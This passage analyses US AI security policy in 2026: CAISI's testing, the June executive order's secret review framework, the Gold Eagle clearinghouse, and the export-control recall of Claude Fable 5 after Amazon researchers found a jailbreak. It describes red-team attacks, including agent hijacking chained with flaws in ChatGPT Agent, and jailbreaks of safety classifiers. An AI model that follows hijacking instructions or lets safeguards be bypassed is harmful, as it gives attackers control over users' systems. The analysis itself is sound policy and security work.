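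Some of CAISI's work was still published. NIST released the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated the page in August. The reported pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception for this Chinese one. On 8 November AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In late October Scale AI, rather than the centre, had unveiled a chemistry benchmark the two developed together, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Some kind of instruction seems likely, but its wording, its scope and whether it still applies are not public.

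As a result, the public now learns more about the hacking abilities of American models from the UK AI Security Institute than from CAISI. If CAISI shares its results only with other agencies, defenders outside government also lose an independent check on developers' claims.

Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the administration could soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. If the findings aren't published, outsiders would find it hard to tell which is happening.

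### What a test can change

A government that runs its own tests can compare models from different companies on the same task. UK AISI could measure how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each performed on the same network, which officials could not have learned from an Anthropic briefing. But the published tests used specially prepared targets, so they could not confirm or refute Anthropic's claim about thousands of serious flaws in real software.

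Testers can also find problems that the developer has missed. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had received early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the product after release. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, which means tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions it would have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

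Some tests have changed a product before launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the two agencies tested several versions of the company's jailbreak defences on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and that the company used their findings to strengthen its safeguards. UK AISI also judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger during their work together. Most of the detail comes from the two developers, who have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. NIST also credits CAISI's work with concrete improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the specifics.

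None of these accounts describes a test that delayed or cancelled a launch, but that is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a developer that held a model back for a few weeks would have little reason to announce it. Still, when the US government intervened in the summer of 2026, CAISI had only a peripheral part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before it went offline, but a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers reportedly prompted the government's order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

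UK AISI has no power over releases either, but in Transformer's view it has more influence within its own government than CAISI has in the US. It works closely with NCSC, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Through those connections, its results can reach people who can act on them, at least by warning British organisations. CAISI had technical results on Fable too, but White House advisers and cabinet members were competing to decide what should happen to the model, and none of them had to follow CAISI's advice.

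## The executive order of 2 June 2026 and its voluntary review framework

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a procedure for deciding which models the US government should see early and for giving officials access to them. CAISI had been testing unreleased models since 2024, but the order does not name it and gives the central decision to NSA.

### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

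Section 3 of the published order gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. They had to consult ONCD, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST.

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order does not define. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to emerge from the classified process.

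The order is unclear about who sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. It first gives the job to the Treasury, NSA and CISA together, but the next sentence reserves "such a determination" for NSA's director, in consultation with the director of CISA, the national cyber director and others. Read literally, NSA's director sets the threshold and CISA's director only advises. Wilson Sonsini reads the second sentence as referring to the decision on each model, which leaves the threshold with the three agencies. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd also leaves it with them. This would give CISA a larger part in setting the threshold. Neither reading gives CISA a veto over the designation of a particular model.

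The framework lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, they can let the government use it before trusted partners do, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also choose those partners together with the government.

The framework provides access to models that already count as covered, but officials can hardly judge whether an unreleased model is covered without testing it. Perhaps developers are supposed to run the benchmark themselves. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes it as one "against which industry may assess their models". A developer would then need staff with clearance to see the benchmark. If officials run the tests instead, the developer may not learn the results, because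 the agencies share them only "as appropriate".

Section 3(c) authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer can ignore a designation, refuse access, or release its model before officials finish testing.

### When the 30 days begin and end

Officials can have a covered model to themselves for at most 30 days, after which the developer may pass it on to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when those partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Press reports often count the 30 days back from the public release instead, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

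Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and software companies on 1 October and to launch it publicly on 15 November. Under the order, the government's 30 days of early access can run from 1 September to 1 October, so officials would first use the model 75 days before the public. If the 30 days ran to the public launch instead, officials would get access on 16 October, 15 days after the banks. CISA was in a similar position with Mythos Preview in the spring.

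Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer that gave officials two days would still comply with the order and would not have to wait for the results. As Wilson Sonsini points out, the government has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, so a slow answer could use up the time the developer had set aside for testing. The order does not say what happens if a developer skips the partner stage, or whether officials keep their access once the partners have theirs.

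### The draft that Trump did not sign

In early May the administration was considering several options, some stronger than the final order. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources describing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. A day later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that a formal government review of all new models was among the options. Some officials preferred to give the government first access to models without the power to block their release, which is close to what Trump signed.

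The spy agencies and the Commerce Department also disagreed about who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Plans for the order appeared to favour the spy agencies. A White House official dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation.

On 19 May ONCD briefed companies on the planned order. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, an American developer of open models. People familiar with the matter told The Information that developers would share their models with the government up to 90 days before release and that Trump could sign the order as soon as 21 May.

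Trump rejected the draft a few hours before the planned signing. He said he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The lobbying firm BGR adds that he reportedly changed his mind after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. BGR does not name a source, so Sacks' role is less certain than Trump's stated reason.

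BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The order shortened the access period from up to 90 days to up to 30; some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce secretary to the consultations, whereas the draft went directly to the head of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry. He thought the two documents were otherwise practically the same.

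If all three periods ended on 1 October, government access could begin on 3 July under the 90-day version, 1 September under the signed order and 17 September under the 14-day proposal. More time allows deeper testing. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 lasted months, and two weeks would not have been enough for many rounds of attack and repair. But a model that officials receive 90 days early may still be unfinished, so their tests could understate what the version partners later get can do. If the developer started the 90 days only after finishing the model, defenders would wait longer for it.

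### CISA's other duties and Gold Eagle

Section 2 of the order required CISA to issue binding directives and other guidance by 2 July to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and expand programmes that provide AI-enabled defensive tools. CISA also had to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of such operators.

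CISA issued its directive on 10 June, eight days after the order. Wilson Sonsini notes that federal contracts often include the requirements of such directives, so some private suppliers may also have to comply. CISA probably found it harder to help others obtain covered models, because it had only just received Mythos Preview itself. The order also makes this work subject to available appropriations, and the agency was short of staff.

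Section 2 also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with ONCD, NSA and CISA. When many organisations scan the same software with similar models, they are likely to find many of the same flaws. Without coordination, its maintainers could receive dozens of reports about one flaw and miss a more serious one. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which repairs should come first and help distribute the patches.

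The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in vulnerabilities from several sectors, prioritise them and coordinate checks. The announcement gave no figures for vulnerabilities received or patches distributed, so it is hard to tell how much work the clearinghouse was doing. Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that developers of open-source models were taking part but did not specify which ones (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

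Companies join Gold Eagle voluntarily and have some reasons for caution. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later subpoena the vulnerability data a company shares. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect participants from some liability, but they would have to check that the information they exchange qualifies. A large collection of unpatched flaws would also be valuable to an attacker. The order does not settle whether the NSA, which helps design the clearinghouse, may use what it learns there against foreign systems.

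### An unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials reviewed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people familiar with the discussions who said that the White House did not plan to publish it.

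Some details of the review's scope have leaked. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reposts a press report, based on people familiar with the private meeting, that the government planned to review only closed models. Semafor reports that other people told Politico the review would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, also drawing on Politico, reports that the White House agreed to a request from the three companies that had commented on the draft to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference.

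The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds alone. Nobody can recall open weights, so a review before release is the last chance to limit their spread. The order's text does not require the exclusion either, since it defines covered frontier models by their capabilities. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Cairncross promoted American open-source AI on the day the White House told developers about the exclusion. He wanted American open models to be competitive and to become the world's preferred choice. A 30-day review could make that harder, and Chinese developers would have little reason to submit to one, but neither consideration makes a capable open model less dangerous.

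It is also unclear who can be a trusted partner, and in particular whether foreign governments qualify. In September the Greek news site enikos.gr, in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relayed a Politico report that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior US official and another person, both unnamed. The official described this as US policy for every new frontier model.

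Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to a group of US organisations while it worked with the government on wider access. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy either started later or allowed exceptions. If the report is right, the administration gives UK AISI lower priority than American testers and may also leave it out of the first group of partners. The public would then learn less about new American models before they launch, because CAISI reportedly does not publish its results.

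Little public evidence shows how officials have used the framework. In late August NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Defense One (2026) reported in September that NSA was helping to implement the classified tests. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive". CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose who took part.

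On 29 September six companies signed a separate White House accord, agreeing to check their own models and hire outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as apparently moving in the opposite direction from the June order. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that when officials met the signatories on 3 December, they set dates for the promised controls. No revision of the June framework is publicly known, and it is unclear how the two arrangements fit together.

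### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework, which the government has still chosen not to publish. A White House official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said the public could not judge the quality of the benchmarks or see which organisations were shaping the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the framework.

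Developers also have reasons to object. Ropes & Gray points out that NSA's criteria will not go through the public comment process usual for federal standards, and companies may not know in advance whether a model passes the threshold. The framework lets them ask, but companies not invited to the August meeting cannot read its terms. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) argues that the secrecy and the preview period together create a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge.

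Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework. They wanted to know which agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models might lead customers to choose Chinese ones.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. As Campus Technology points out, a detailed benchmark for offensive hacking could help malicious actors evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer could also train a model on published tasks, which would make the model's score useless as a measure of general ability. Publishing the threshold carries a smaller risk, though a developer could tune its model to score just below it to avoid review.

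A Semafor column defends the secrecy on different grounds, arguing that there is not much to hide yet because most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector and nobody can really certify a model as safe. In this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. But if the framework contains so little, publishing it would do the government little harm and would warn customers not to treat a completed review as proof of safety.

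None of these arguments is a strong reason to keep the procedure secret. The government could, without revealing any test questions, publish how long a decision takes, who may use a submitted model, how officials protect it and whether a developer can appeal. UK AISI already publishes success rates and general descriptions of its cyber ranges. The senators proposed a similar division when they asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

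### What declining might cost

Developers can legally decline to participate, but they cannot opt out of designation, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, noted in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). NSA can label a model using a benchmark that the developer cannot see or contest, and the developer can choose only whether to hand over access. In practice, NSA would find it hard to assess an unreleased model without the developer's help, but after a public launch it could test the model much as any customer can.

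The "covered frontier model" label could still lead to duties under other laws. Wilson Sonsini considers such a model a strong candidate for export controls. The firm also notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require model developers to give information to the Commerce Department. A later administration could do the same.

Section 3(c) would not prevent this. It provides that Section 3 does not authorize a licensing scheme, but it does not forbid officials from using their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part would need other legal grounds to sue.

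Campus Technology also lists procurement, research funding and classified deployments among the government's sources of leverage over developers, but the administration has not confirmed that it will attach conditions to any of them. Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could turn the framework into a standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company. A developer that stayed out might then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. Smaller companies could also find the process more expensive than OpenAI or Google would, because they have fewer security staff and contacts in government.

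Taking part also has drawbacks. A participant gives officials an unreleased, commercially valuable model, and the details of how it would be protected were still unsettled when Ropes & Gray reviewed the order. The firm notes that early access could give trusted partners an advantage over their competitors. A foreign developer may have to explain to its own government why it gave a model to an American intelligence agency.

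The government's actions in June gave developers further reason to doubt that they could safely decline the framework. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June. Later that month, while officials were still designing the framework, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Any developer considering a refusal in August would have known about both actions, although neither was a punishment for declining the framework, which did not yet exist.

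The choice of partners may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early users. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Both statements could be accurate if officials can veto the partner list but not the release. If officials rejected a list, the developer would still have to drop some partners, delay the early release or leave the framework.

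No developer is publicly known to have faced consequences for declining the review. This is only weak evidence that developers can safely decline, because neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part.

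## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: an export-control order three days after release

Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had just released. US officials and UK AISI had already tested the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known time the US has applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

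### From release to shutdown and back

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up.

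Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one within two days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico report that Amazon was instead answering a request from the administration for feedback, so it is unclear who raised the subject first.

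On Friday 12 June, Bessent met with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and others to decide on a response. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Politico that officials first called around noon and that Amodei joined about 75 minutes later. The officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the model down. In three calls, Amodei argued that they had misunderstood the problem.

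Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 pm it had shut off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

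According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would force him to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the administration used a restriction on foreigners to get the full recall it wanted.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the first talks had stalled by 16 June. Ten days later, a second letter from Lutnick, quoted by Tech Policy Press, exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

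Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the decision followed a review of national security concerns. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while the company discussed wider access with the government.

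### How a letter can stop an export

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau usually works through published rules and lists of controlled items. It can also send a single company a private letter, known as an "is-informed" letter, requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign person.

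Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that worry some factual basis. But the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, regardless of country or purpose, and the firm finds no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

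The restriction could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an Anthropic engineer on a work visa is. The rule fits that case fairly well if the engineer can handle the model's weights.

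The rule fits ordinary Fable users much less well. They send requests to a server and get answers back, but never see the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The bureau stated in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. Companies also rely on the bureau's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the bureau did not yet have this power.

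Commerce could argue that access to an AI model amounts to release, because a foreign developer can copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay also gives reason to doubt this argument, because the regulations exclude the machine-readable version of a program from the deemed-export rule even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes another argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. In that case, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers. However, Rozenshtein wrote this before Bloomberg published the letter, which applied the licence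 requirement to the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The law on deemed exports is settled enough to cover someone who receives the weights. Applying it to hundreds of millions of people typing questions relies on an interpretation that the government had not used before and has not publicly defended.

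### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic had a few hours' notice at most. A person close to the company told the Washington Post that the administration first threatened export controls on the day it imposed them (article carried by The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*). The controls took effect as soon as the letter arrived.

Lutnick's letter cited legal provisions but did not explain why restricting Fable was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic complained that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak. It therefore had to rely on phone calls, and on a report it believed to be the source, to work out what to fix.

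Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. A licence would have let Anthropic serve approved foreign users. To contest the order itself, the company could negotiate or go to court, and it chose to negotiate. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that a lawsuit could have been awkward for Anthropic, since Amodei had argued earlier that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models.

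Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to cancel the directive. It argued in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. A ruling could have settled whether remote access is an export, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the department grounds to argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

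In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out how a lawyer would defend the government's approach. On this argument, officials who believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities need to act fast, so they should stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. This is reasonable in an emergency if someone then judges the merits quickly and the company knows what question is being reviewed. Here the review took 18 days, and the government never published the question or the answer.

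### The government's account

The administration gave its reasons through officials, most of them anonymous, and through David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner had warned the government of a jailbreak, that Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP quotes a senior White House official as telling Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

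Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox Business also reports a claim that Amazon and five unnamed companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That claim goes well beyond Anthropic's description of the problem.

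Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The accounts can partly be reconciled if Amodei said that the finding was minor and that the model should stay up. Officials may have taken this as a refusal while he thought he was correcting a mistake. No recording or transcript is public.

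The government had another complaint besides the jailbreak. Some weeks earlier, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. The company then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. Two White House officials told the Post that Anthropic took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly cut off the firm, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the firm's name. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA already wanted export controls at that point, but others in the administration advised against them.

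*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single anonymous source for another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

These earlier complaints help explain why the government chose export controls. If officials were worried about who could use Mythos abroad, restricting foreign access addressed that directly. It was a clumsy response to a flaw in Fable's safeguards, which an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one. One official told the Post that the government would lift the controls once Anthropic had both accounted for everyone with access to Mythos and strengthened Fable.

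Critics suspected that the order was connected to Anthropic's ongoing lawsuit against the Pentagon over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Sacks' denial is less convincing because it did not explain the difference in treatment.

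### What the Amazon report showed

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about whether this gave an attacker anything new.

Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the Amazon researchers had made Fable do something that anyone could already do with a weaker model, and shutting it down would have hindered attackers very little.

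But comparing models on these tasks doesn't settle how far the technique could reach, because powerful and weak models can both succeed on easy flaws. To show that the bypass was dangerous, someone would have to use it on problems that Mythos can solve and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no such abilities, while the official who spoke to Fox Business says it exposed all of them. The Amazon report would help settle the disagreement, but neither Amazon nor the government has published it.

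Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a pioneer of programmes that pay researchers to report flaws. According to the trade site Techzine, she concluded that it showed standard defensive work and no jailbreak, and she says she is the only outside expert to have read it. Her conclusion gives Anthropic some independent support on what the report contains, but it does not confirm the company's tests of the other models, which she is not reported to have repeated.

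More than a hundred security specialists, including Moussouris, also signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the controls. According to Axios, they wrote that other leading models had the same issue. Their experience with those models gives that claim some weight, but if Moussouris is right that no other outsider had seen the report, nearly all of them were judging the report second-hand.

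The government has made less public. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but did not give the results or say whether the tests came before the letter. Nobody has confirmed the claim about five other companies or the suspected Chinese access.

The public knows CAISI's view only through the two parties to the dispute. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios says that CAISI and NSA found the company's first changes inadequate and made it do more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have a specific weakness. CAISI has published nothing that shows which account better reflects its view. By the official's account, CAISI had more say over the repair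 than over the decision to impose the controls.

### The new safeguard and its cost

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors the exchange and blocks the behaviour described in the report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same figure. It applies only to this technique, not to jailbreaks in general, and no outside tester has published a measurement of it.

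Anthropic admits that the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. The company had already set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak would have to get through a wide "safety margin" before it reached anything dangerous. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique got only as far as this margin. Because defenders routinely find and test flaws, each widening of the margin makes Fable less useful to the people it was supposed to help.

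When Fable blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is correct, the repair satisfied the government but did little to limit what an attacker could learn from the tasks in the report. The classifier may still have closed a serious hole if the government was right that the technique reached much further. That question is unresolved, and the case for the recall also depends on it.

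According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider this impossible with current methods, and the 99 per cent figure implies that officials eventually accepted something less. The government has not said whether 95 per cent would have been enough.

### A scale for jailbreaks and four commitments

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

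- Capability gain: how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score close to zero for capability gain on the proposed scale and low for breadth. It would probably score high for ease, because Anthropic described the jailbreak to officials as relatively simple. The proposal does not yet say how to combine these scores. A sensible rule would give most weight to capability gain, since an easy jailbreak poses little danger if what it unlocks is freely available, but capability gain was what the government disputed. A common scale would at least have shown the two sides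 which measurement they needed to make.

The proposal also deals mainly with what developers should do. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the mitigations would come too late to prevent the first attacks. The company does not suggest a score at which a government should be able to demand a model's withdrawal.

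Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help with testing. It will promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests. Finally, it will work with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

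The extra staff and computing power could help CAISI considerably, since it is short of both. Anthropic also committed to early access, but it did not say how many days that would mean, and it did not promise to wait for the results or to withdraw a model on request. It had already let the government test Fable before launch, so more early access would not by itself prevent another order like the one in June.

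### Testing without a standard for recall

Before launch, testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and the best result they could report was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. On 12 June, officials had to decide whether a narrow jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify a recall. No law, agreement or published guideline specified what kind of finding would justify one, so the testing gave Anthropic no assurance that the model could stay on the market.

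CEPA, a Washington policy institute, overstates the testers' power when it says the government had "reviewed and cleared" Fable before launch, since neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the authority to clear a model. But it asks the right questions about the decision to withdraw Fable: who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence, and through what process.

The outcome in June could have been different if the government had announced that it would order a recall only when a jailbreak gave users a substantial ability they could not get from other available models. Officials would then have had to compare the model with GPT-5.5 before sending the letter, and Anthropic would have known what evidence to bring. A rule that any successful jailbreak justified a recall would also have been clear, but it would have removed every leading model from the market.

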